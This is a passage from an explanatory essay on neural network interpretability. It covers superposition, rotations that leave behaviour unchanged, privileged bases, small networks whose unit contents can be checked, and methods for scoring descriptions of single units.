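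In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network could use, such as the presence of a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues suppose that each feature has a direction in the layer, meaning a fixed list of numbers, one per unit. When a feature is present with strength x, the network adds x times that list to the layer's activations. If several features are present, their contributions add up.

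To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and sums the products. If all the features' directions are perpendicular, the sum depends only on the strength of that feature. But a layer of n units can have at most n perpendicular directions.

Many more directions fit in a layer if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. For any fixed overlap allowed between them, however small, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of units. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in a layer of 100 units and by about 0.01 in a layer of 10,000, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1.

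Because the directions overlap, reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts this interference at about √(k/d) when k features are active in a layer of d units and the directions are random. Ten active features in 1,000 units give interference of about 0.1, and a hundred give about 0.3. Interference in this formula depends on the number of active features, not on the total number stored, so superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

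The remaining interference is small, and a threshold can filter it out. The next layer can subtract a small constant from each reading and replace negative results with zero, which leaves only the strong readings.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds this arrangement. Their network receives a list of feature strengths x, squeezes it into a smaller number of hidden units h, and tries to reconstruct the list:

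h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and multiplying by Wᵀ reads the activations along all those directions. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the features. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network encoded depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always present, the network encoded the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not encode the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it encoded four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it encoded all five. Without the max(0, …) step, a network of this kind never benefits from encoding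 more features than it has hidden units, however sparse they are.

### Five features in two units

At 90% sparsity the five directions form a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbors. The hidden units in this network have no threshold of their own, so their activations can be negative. If feature 1 points along unit 1, then for any feature at full strength, unit 1's activation is the cosine of the feature's angle and unit 2's is the sine.

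| Feature present | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading along feature 2's direction | Reading after subtracting 0.31 and removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 | 0 |

Unit 1 outputs 0.31 for both feature 2 and feature 5, and −0.81 for both feature 3 and feature 4. It also outputs 0.31 when feature 1 is present at about a third of its full strength. An observer who sees only unit 1 therefore cannot tell which feature is present.

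The next layer can still recover feature 2 by using both units. It computes 0.31 × (unit 1) + 0.95 × (unit 2), which gives 1.00 for feature 2 and at most 0.31 for any other single feature. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 2 and 0 for each of the others. Slightly larger weights bring the 0.69 to 1. The trained networks did roughly this, with a slight negative bias and longer direction vectors to compensate for it.

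The method fails when features coincide. Features 1 and 3 at full strength together produce activations of 0.19 and 0.59. Feature 2 alone, at strength 0.62, produces the same two activations, so no method could distinguish the two cases from these numbers. Two or more of the five features coincide in about 8% of inputs when each is present 10% of the time, and in 81% when each is present half the time.

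This small network poses a problem for both sides of the dispute over the argument from distribution. Its contents are definite, because each of its five features has a direction, but individual units do not have those contents. The directions play the same role as the fixed waves in a Fourier sum. Elhage and colleagues could identify the directions because they had supplied the features, but nobody has a list of the features for a network that predicts the properties of materials.

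The amount of superposition also depends on how the network is trained, as well as on the target. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports experiments on a similar network with 1,000 features, in which more frequent features tended to be better represented. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights toward zero, changed how many features the network represented. Two research groups that train on the same data with different weight decay could therefore get units that differ quite a lot in readability.

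Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence of interference in language models. In *Signal in the Noise*, they showed that pushing a model's activations along one direction also shifted its output toward an unrelated topic whose direction overlapped with the first.

### Storing is cheaper than computing

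The number of features a layer can hold depends on the method used to read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, illustrates this with two features in a single unit, one that raises the unit's activation h and one that lowers it. A method that can discard negative numbers recovers the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h), and its errors become negligible as the features become sparser. A method limited to weighted sums leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

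The gap persists in larger layers. Suppose any k features can be active at once. A single weighted-sum reader that works for every such combination requires a number of units nearly proportional to k². A sparse optimization method, which searches for a short list of features that would account for the activations, can work with a number proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The contents that matter in a network are those its next layer can read by computing weighted sums and applying a threshold. A more powerful outside method might find features that the network cannot use, which is why Harding wanted probes to be plausible stand-ins for the later layers.

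Networks also have to compute with what they store. Li and colleagues worked out what this requires for a simple task. A layer of d units stores m yes-or-no features, of which k are present at a time. For every pair of features, a separate readout unit must indicate whether both are present. It adds the readings for its two features. Without interference the total would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5.

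If k is small enough compared with m, the layer needs about 8k log m units for all the readout units to be right with high probability. Moving the threshold closer to 2 reduces this to about 2k log m, because pairs with at most one feature present far outnumber pairs with both, so most possible errors are false alarms. Since the number of units needed grows with log m, squaring the number of stored features only doubles it.

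The formula counts only the units in the storage layer. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has its own readout unit. The saving is smaller if the answers must also fit into a narrow layer so that the network can keep computing with them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarizes two constructions from 2024. Hänni and colleagues showed how layers of d units can carry out a sparse computation that would otherwise need about d^1.5 units per layer, and Adler and Shavit came close to d². For d = 1,000, these are about 32,000 and a million units per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

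These results concern which weights exist, and training may not find them. Still, they make it plausible that a large network could use many more features than it has units. If so, most units would have to take part in several features, and a search for one content per unit would fail even though the network had many contents.

### Rotating the units

Superposition is not the only way to make units unreadable. Take a layer with two units and just two features, where unit 1 is active for mammals and unit 2 for animals that fly. Now replace them with two new units:

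new unit 1 = 0.71 × (mammal − flies)

new unit 2 = 0.71 × (mammal + flies)

For a cow, both new units output 0.71. For an owl they output −0.71 and 0.71, and for a fruit bat 0 and 1.41. This rotates the layer's activations by 45 degrees. The next layer can undo the rotation by computing 0.71 × (new unit 1 + new unit 2) wherever it previously used "mammal", and 0.71 × (new unit 2 − new unit 1) wherever it used "flies". The network then gives exactly the same output for every input.

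This works for any linear layer, meaning one whose units output their weighted sums without a further function. If W₁ holds the weights into the layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the two steps together multiply the input by W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The matrix Q can be any invertible matrix, meaning one that another matrix can undo, and need not be a rotation. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes a layer in which "noun", "singular" and "animal" each start with their own unit. After a change of coordinates, the first unit outputs 0.5 for "noun", 1.5 for "singular" and 6 for "animal", and the network behaves as before.

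A network's behavior therefore cannot determine the contents of units in a linear layer. Someone who recorded the network's output for every possible input would have no evidence that the units stood for "mammal" and "flies" rather than for the two mixtures. This is a stronger result than Duede's objection about retraining, because retraining usually changes the network's behavior at least slightly, whereas here the contents of the units change without any change in behavior.

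The pentagon network has the same freedom. If we turn the pentagon by 18 degrees, feature 2 points straight along unit 2, and unit 1 outputs 0.95, 0, −0.95, −0.59 and 0.59 for the five features at full strength. It can now tell all five apart at that strength, although the reconstructions are the same as before. So unit 1's confusion of features 3 and 4 was a consequence of the angle at which the pentagon happened to lie. (It would still confuse features of varying strength.)

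Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full extent of this freedom for networks with one hidden linear layer by deriving equations for every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible. In one example, the network learns where each of a set of items belongs in a hierarchy. They found a solution in which the hidden activations of the items, plotted together, form a picture of an elephant. The network still does the task perfectly, even though its hidden layer shows no trace of the hierarchy.

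The training data completely determine how similar any two items' activations are among solutions with the smallest possible weights, and among those that minimize the combined size of the hidden activations and outgoing weights. In both cases, the layer's activations can still be rotated freely. A researcher could therefore learn from such a layer which items the network represents similarly, but the individual units would remain arbitrary.

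Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network toward solutions with small weights and activations, because large ones magnify the damage from noise. Accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not have this effect. The finding may explain why separately trained networks often have similar overall patterns in which inputs they represent alike, but it gives no reason to expect their units to match.

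### How activation functions single out the units

Most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function, such as max(0, x), to each unit separately, so a rotation no longer cancels out. Suppose the weighted sums for two units are 1 and −1. The function turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, as before, we get 1.41 and 0, which the function leaves unchanged. Undoing the rotation then gives 1 and −1, so the next layer receives those values instead of 1 and 0.

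Elhage and colleagues call the units of such a layer a privileged basis, because the architecture treats the units' directions differently from all others. With max(0, …), some changes to the weights still leave the network's output exactly the same. One can swap two units along with their weights, or double a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. The rescaling is harmless for interpretation, since the unit still responds to the same inputs.

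A more important freedom, which Braun and colleagues point out, is that one can add a unit with any incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. Such a unit might respond only to dogs, and a researcher who looked at nothing but its responses would think it was a perfect dog detector, but it would have no effect on the output.

Researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. Finding these weights took deliberate optimization, and preserving the labels is a weaker requirement than preserving the exact outputs. Even so, a nonlinear network can label a fixed set of examples correctly with very different hidden contents.

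In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, using activation functions that act along directions other than the units' own. Bird then measured what share of the activation patterns lay close to each direction. After training, the patterns clustered around the directions the function acted along, not around the units, and there was no such clustering before training. This is good evidence that, at least in small networks, the units' directions are special because the activation function acts along them, though a cluster of activations around a direction need not have a clear meaning.

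A privileged basis tends to align features with units, but superposition counteracts this. When Elhage and colleagues added max(0, …) to the hidden layer of their network, many units each represented a single feature. As they made the features sparser, more units became polysemantic, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic units.

### Comparing units with random directions

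If units are special in practice, they should be easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. The first well-known test suggested that they are not. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied AlexNet, an image classifier, and networks that recognize handwritten digits. They searched held-out images for the ones that most strongly activated a given unit, then did the same for random mixtures of units, or directions. The images seemed to belong together whether they were found with a unit or a random direction. One random direction, for instance, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

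Their evidence was a visual comparison of small groups of images. The images that most strongly activate any direction have something in common in the network's activations, so many of them would probably look alike whether or not the direction is special. Showing that units are no better than random directions requires counting how often each kind matches a recognizable concept.

*Network Dissection* (2017) counted the different concepts matched by 256 units in a late layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. People had labeled objects, parts, textures and colors in a set of images, and a concept was included if its labeled regions matched the regions that activated at least one unit. Randomly rotating the layer reduced the number of concepts by 80%. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a next layer that undoes the rotation would classify images equally well.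 So units in this layer match human concepts much more often than random directions do, and we could not have learned this from the network's accuracy.

In language models the advantage is much smaller. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No function acts on its units one by one, so in theory one could rotate it freely. For each unit in one model, they found the best-matching unit in another, then measured how well the two units' activations correlated on new sentences. They compared Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 12 others, including a copy trained from a different random start. The average correlation was 0.27 for the models' own units and 0.25 after a random rotation.

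The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons. On average, the units also beat random rotations at matching human brain responses to sentences, and at matching linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. But the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues found matched other models and linguistic properties far better than the units did. They call the units "partially canonical". A polysemantic unit can carry information about several properties and still carry more about one of them than a random direction would.

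Training produces most of this small advantage. In pairs of models that differed in their random start and the order of their training data, the units' advantage over a random rotation averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, a widely used training procedure that scales the adjustment to each weight separately and so does not treat all rotations alike. If Adam is the cause, the units stand out partly for a reason unrelated to language.

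*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes that special directions arise from the constraints of the task itself, which would tie units more closely to their subject matter. A hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so networks that solve it efficiently may have to develop similar units. De Varda and colleagues note that the theory covers layers that apply a function to each unit and does not predict what they found in the residual stream. They also note that units in vision networks come much closer to the best possible rotation than units in language models do. Language may require each layer to carry many kinds of information at once, from word endings to the topic of a conversation, which would leave fewer units free to specialize.

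## Small networks whose contents can be checked

When a small network is trained on an invented task, researchers have something close to an answer key for what its units represent. The people who design the task know which facts matter to it and how those facts fit together, and they can often check every unit on every possible input. There is no answer key for a large language model, so if a researcher reports that one of its units stands for plural nouns, others can test the claim but can't look up the right answer.

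### The family-tree network

The best case for reading a network unit by unit comes from *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, in which Hinton (1986) trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve members in three generations, and the two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees contain 104 facts about twelve relationships, such as father, wife and aunt. One fact is that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. The network receives a person and a relationship, and must turn on the output unit of everyone who has that relationship to the person.

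Each person has a separate input unit, so the input doesn't encode that Colin is English or that he has anything in common with his sister Charlotte. These 24 input units feed into only six hidden units, too few to give each person one, so the network must use a distributed code. The relationships have six hidden units of their own, and two more hidden layers combine the two groups.

The contents of the six units are unusually easy to read. Only one person's input unit is active at a time, so a hidden unit's response to a person depends only on the weight from that person's input unit and any bias, which is the same for everyone. Hinton could therefore see how a unit responds to all 24 people by looking at its 24 incoming weights. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians, and most of the other units ignore nationality. Unit 2 represents a person's generation, with an intermediate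 activation for the middle one, and unit 6 represents their branch of the family, although the input contains no explicit information about either.

These distinctions are useful because they let one rule cover many facts. For example, a husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, so a network with a unit for generation can use this rule to narrow down the answer to every question about husbands. Hinton calls such a rule a micro-inference.

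None of the six person units encodes sex, which surprised Hinton at first. But the relationship determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, and the sex of the person asked about makes no difference. One of the six relationship units encodes only the sex of the answer. Hinton suggests that a relationship like "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the first person's sex. The absence of a person unit for sex makes the labels more believable, because someone who was merely projecting familiar categories onto the weights would probably have found one.

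Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and tested it on the other four, then repeated this from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. An answer counted as correct only if the right output units were above 0.5 and all the others were below it, so a lucky guess was unlikely. Simple associations would also have led to wrong answers, because the person in each test fact had appeared in training only with other answers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account of this network, mentions only the perfect score.

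Eight test questions are very few, and Hinton identified contents for only three of the six person units. He did this by eye, without switching any units off, so the evidence that the network uses these contents is indirect. The training procedure shrank each weight by 0.2% after every update, so a weight could stay large only if it kept reducing the error. The shrinking was intended to make the weights easier to interpret, and it did.

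Shrinking the weights can also split a content between two units. If a job needs a weight of w, two units can share it with weights of 0.5w each. The sum of their squared weights is then 2 × (0.5w)² = 0.5w², half the w² for a single unit. Hinton reports that pairs of units sometimes developed very similar weights for this reason.

To avoid arguing about whether a unit really means "old", Hinton also suggests listing the people who activate it and asking whether dividing people this way helps to express the regularities of the domain. A set like "cow, owl or salmon" would fail that test.

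A content can be exact without having a name. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs is the same read in either direction. Dividing the first hidden unit's weights by a common factor gives approximately

s = 4(x₁ − x₆) − (x₂ − x₅) + 2(x₃ − x₄)

The first hidden unit turns on when s is positive and the second when s is negative, and either one turns the output off. For on-off inputs, s is zero only if the row is symmetrical. So we know what both units do for all 64 possible inputs, although "s is positive" doesn't match any ordinary concept. The network encodes symmetry by leaving both hidden units off, so neither unit stands for symmetry.

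### Many explanations for one tiny network

Hinton found one convincing explanation of the family-tree network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network might have several equally good explanations. They trained tiny networks to compute logic gates and searched for every explanation that passed the usual tests.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. Explaining it requires identifying which simpler logic gates it combines and which units compute them. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways. For instance, a network can compute "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1" and check that both are true, or compute "both are 1" and "neither is 1" and check that both are false.

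In the first of two searches, the researchers deleted every possible combination of units and connections and kept the remaining parts, called circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate that fits its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labelings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

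In the second, they began with a formula for XOR and looked for units that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, recorded the unit's activation, and inserted it while the network processed another input. If the unit computes the given step, the output should change exactly as the formula predicts. With only two formulas, 159 matches passed every test.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labelings of one circuit in a second XOR network. In twelve of them, the first unit computes "at most one input is 1" and the second computes "neither input is 1". In the other twelve, these two labels are swapped.

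Each unit can be read as more than one logic gate because its activation is high when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are. A logic gate has only two output values, so the interpreter must choose a threshold. For the first unit, a threshold of 0.321 gives "neither" and a threshold of −0.003 gives "at most one". Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring yes-or-no contents. The description "the fewer inputs are on, the higher the activation" needs no threshold, but it leaves open which difference in activation matters to the rest of the network.

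The swapping test does better on this point. In the same network, twelve matches across four formulas passed it. In all twelve, the second unit tracks whether both inputs are 1. The first and third units, when a match includes them, track whether at least one input is 1. (Some matches reverse 0 and 1, which makes no real difference.) The twelve explanations differ in how they write the formula and which of two interchangeable units they include, but they give the first-layer units the same meanings. Counting explanations can therefore exaggerate how uncertain the contents of single units are. But the first network had far more matches for fewer formulas, so this agreement may not be typical.

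As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. These figures may be too low, because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the swapping test.

By contrast, networks with three units per hidden layer had significantly fewer explanations as the number of gates they had to compute at once rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. This fits the idea in *Contravariance Theory* that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

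A reasonable defense of interpretability research is that the number of explanations doesn't matter, as long as they predict what the network will do and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. This defense does not support the fine-grained view, since several equally useful explanations may assign different contents to the same unit.

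Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to choose between them either. In these experiments, it didn't narrow the explanations to one, and needing an extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different account of how a network works.

### The same picture from very different units

While Méloux and colleagues compared different explanations of one network, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares different networks with the same behavior. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the center of a picture, and outputs the point's color. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of what the network does. A hidden unit's activations at every point also form a picture, which shows the unit's response to every possible input.

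The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The site then produced variations of the networks behind those images, occasionally adding units or connections. One series of these choices led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layers but random starting weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull with gradient descent, the standard method. The two networks' images look identical.

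The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, no hidden layer is symmetrical. Its units show irregular patches and fine ripples that combine into a symmetrical skull only at the output.

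Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull wink or open its mouth. In an evolved picture of an apple, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing one weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

Rotating a layer can hide readable contents, so the trained network might have had the same organization in other directions. Kumar and colleagues looked along the directions in which each layer's activations vary most and found only slightly more order. They also varied weights along random directions, which again distorted the trained network's skull but left the evolved network's recognizable. These tests don't cover every direction, but they make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation for the disorder. Networks that used only max(0, x) as their activation function were disorganized too.

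The important fact for the argument from distribution is that gradient descent could have produced the evolved network's readable units. The two networks have the same layers, but gradient descent found a different solution. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the networks' outputs, which look the same at every point.

The evidence is three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and people judged the organization by eye. The task also did little to encourage gradient descent to find symmetry, because training supplied the correct color of every point and never required inferring one side of the skull from the other. The family-tree network, by contrast, had to encode 24 people in six units, which favors distinctions that apply to many facts.

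Gradient descent is not necessarily the cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same evolutionary procedure, without human visitors, to target Picbreeder images directly. It produced much larger networks than the originals. They suspect that the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes built on that symmetry. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), tries to encourage similar regularity by adding a learned term to the training error.

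A logic task in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) also shows training missing a readable solution. The network must say whether a formula with eight clauses is true. Each clause has four inputs of its own, and the formula is true if all four inputs of any clause are on. Eight hidden units are enough for a perfect local solution, with one unit per clause:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

This unit outputs 1 if its clause is true and 0 otherwise. But a trained network with eight hidden units was right only 78.7% of the time, and its units mixed several clauses. The researchers then split each unit into smaller ones without increasing the number of weights. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random and to 99.4% when they kept each clause's connections together. The original network had enough units to represent each clause separately, so its mixing was not forced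 by a shortage of units, as mixing can be in other networks.

### When an easy feature drowns out a hard one

A unit's clear response can also hide something just as important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that answers two independent questions about a list of on-off inputs. The easy question is whether one particular input is on, and the hard one is whether an odd number of four other inputs are on. The network answers both perfectly on new examples, and each answer has its own output, so the two features matter equally to the task.

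In the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard feature for about 5%. Most individual units respond to the easy feature. Even the units that carry information about the hard feature usually vary more with the easy one.

An invented pair of units shows how the network can still get both answers right. Let E be 1 if the easy feature is present and 0 otherwise, and let H be the same for the hard feature:

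unit 1 = 3E + H

unit 2 = 3E + 1 − H

If each feature is present half the time, E accounts for 90% of the variance of each unit and H for 10%. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate each unit most strongly would probably label both units "E". But subtracting the second unit from the first gives 2H − 1, which is 1 when the hard feature is present and −1 when it is absent, so the next layer can recover H exactly.

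In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) confirmed that the network uses both features. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the average activations when it is present and when it is absent, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations or subtracted it. This reversed the network's answer to one question without affecting its answer to the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift in the activations, as expected if it accounts for less of the activity.

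Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy feature first, almost at once. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, and each way leaves a different pattern in the units. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted all the activity related to its four inputs. This required knowing which inputs were relevant, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar network would not know that.

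The bias sometimes favors the harder feature. One common type of image network represented color more strongly than shape, but another favored shape, even though shape was harder to learn. With some training settings, the small logic networks also ended up slightly favoring the hard feature. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming that weaker signals always belong to harder features.

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme case from cryptography, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result has a definite meaning that is unreadable without the key. This is the situation described in the argument from distribution, and it shows that contents can in principle be both definite and hidden. But we know the encrypted numbers mean something because someone encoded them, not because we can't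 read them. Lampinen and colleagues also note that such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why brains and trained networks tend toward simpler codes.

### From small networks to large ones

A single small network can refute a general claim. The family-tree network shows that units in a distributed code can have contents of their own, and the trained skull network shows that a network can get everything right without organizing its units around its target's structure. Neither example shows how common such units are in a network trained on millions of documents or measurements.

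Larger networks could be easier or harder to read unit by unit. Kumar and colleagues consider it possible that a network trained on enough different skulls would start to represent symmetry once and reuse it, but also that more examples might just produce more disorganized networks with lower error. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, larger layers allowed more explanations, while additional tasks allowed fewer. A large model has far more units than their networks and also performs far more tasks.

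Checking every possible explanation of a large network is infeasible, but Méloux and colleagues extended the test a little. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with two layers of 128 units followed by a few layers of only three units each. Those last layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that could perform the layers' part of the task. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, it can be combined with each of the 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many.

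*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that language models with up to 1.4 billion weights also contain different circuits for the same task, but that these circuits are interchangeable in function. If that is typical, researchers might agree about what a part of the network does even when they disagree about which units do it. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis led to circuits that were not interchangeable.

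*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the exhaustive search in real language models. It takes the small group of units that a researcher would name as responsible for an answer and tests every subset of it. Alternative subsets that could do the same job were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. The evidence may therefore identify a unit's role more precisely for some inputs than for others, even within a single trained model.

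## Describing what single units respond to

The units of a large language model have no labels, so researchers usually start interpreting one by collecting the inputs that activate it most. They write down what those inputs have in common, then check whether the description predicts the unit's activations on other inputs. This method needs only the model and a large collection of text or images, and a computer can repeat it for every unit in a network. But the results depend heavily on which inputs the researchers look at, and estimates of how many meanings a typical unit has vary widely across studies from the past two years.

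### From the strongest examples to a score

For a language model, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record the unit's activation at every token, which is a word or a piece of a word.
2. Keep the passages with the highest activations, often a few dozen.
3. Ask a person or another language model to describe what they share.
4. Give the description, but not the activations, to a judge who predicts how active the unit will be on new text.
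5. Compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by calculating their correlation.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for when the predictions are optimally rescaled.

Suppose a researcher looks at the three inputs that a unit responds to most strongly and describes them as "instruments played with a bow". A colleague who has seen more of the data suggests "wood and things made of wood".

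| Word | Activation | Prediction from "bowed instruments" | Prediction from "wood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| cello | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| viola | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| plywood | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| oak | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| sawdust | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| trumpet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| singer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first description fits the strongest responses almost perfectly but misses all three moderate ones. Its correlation with the activations is still 0.86. The second description has a correlation of 0.88, so these ten words barely distinguish the two.

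Oak comes up more often than violas in ordinary text. A sample of 1,000 words might include two that name bowed instruments, each with an activation of 9, 40 that name other wooden things, each with an activation of 5, and 958 that don't activate the unit. On this sample the score for "bowed instruments" drops to 0.37, and the score for "wood" rises to 0.99. Only the sample has changed. A score therefore depends on the sample as well as the description, and a sample made up of the strongest examples favors descriptions that are too narrow.

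Purely random text has the opposite problem. If a unit responds strongly to one word in a million, a random sample will probably contain no strong responses, and the score will depend entirely on weak ones.

Some studies use an easier test called detection, in which the judge only has to say whether a passage activates the unit. If the judge only has to tell passages about violins from random ones, the description "music" would do nearly as well as "bowed instruments", even though "music" is wrong about both trumpets and plywood.

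### From labeled photographs to GPT-4

*Network Dissection*, a 2017 study, matched units with labeled regions of photographs, using a list of labels that people had drawn up before looking at any units. This made labeling quick and objective, but a unit could only receive a label that was on the list. The method also looked for one good label per unit, so a unit with two unrelated triggers might receive a label for one of them and seem to respond to nothing else.

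Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, became the standard example of this danger. It is the unit Chris Olah and colleagues described as responding to cats' whiskers and car fronts. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) show that photographs of a cat's head, a car body and bees each activate it. They conclude that units generally do not represent separate concepts, and that analyzing them one at a time is "a hopeless enterprise". One unit can't support such a general conclusion, but it shows that a label like "cat detector" could fit every example a researcher had checked and still be badly wrong.

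In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a similar problem in the language model BERT and called it an "interpretability illusion". A unit's strongest examples in one collection of sentences suggested a single simple concept. Its strongest examples in another collection suggested a different one, though either list would have looked convincing by itself.

OpenAI automated the whole procedure in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an older, smaller language model, and then used it to predict the unit's activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 units, or 1.7%. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. The description "bowed instruments" exceeded it on the ten words but not on the thousand.

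Nick Cammarata, the project's founder, adds in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that 1.7% was the figure on the project's most generous measure. Another 2023 study, which used a human rater, had an equally poor result. The median unit in a small one-layer language model scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Many researchers gave up on units because of these numbers. But a low score has at least three possible causes. The unit may have no compact meaning, the describer may have missed the meaning, or the meaning may not fit into one short phrase. The 2023 scores could not distinguish between these causes, but more recent methods try to do so.

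### Counting the meanings of a unit

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, replaced the written description with a position in a space of meanings. They collect the images that most strongly activate a unit, 30 in their main experiments, and crop each one to the part responsible for the activation. Then they pass the crops through CLIP, a separate model that assigns similar lists of numbers to images and texts with similar content. The average of these lists represents the unit:

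ϑ = (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(x₃₀)) / 30

Here F(x) is CLIP's list for the crop x. To find units for a concept, one can use CLIP to convert the concept's name into a list and look for the units whose average points in the most similar direction. The same comparison can be used to give each unit the closest label from a fixed set, or no label if none is close enough. Dreyer and colleagues use this to look for units that respond to irrelevant features of the data, for example in a model that diagnoses skin cancer.

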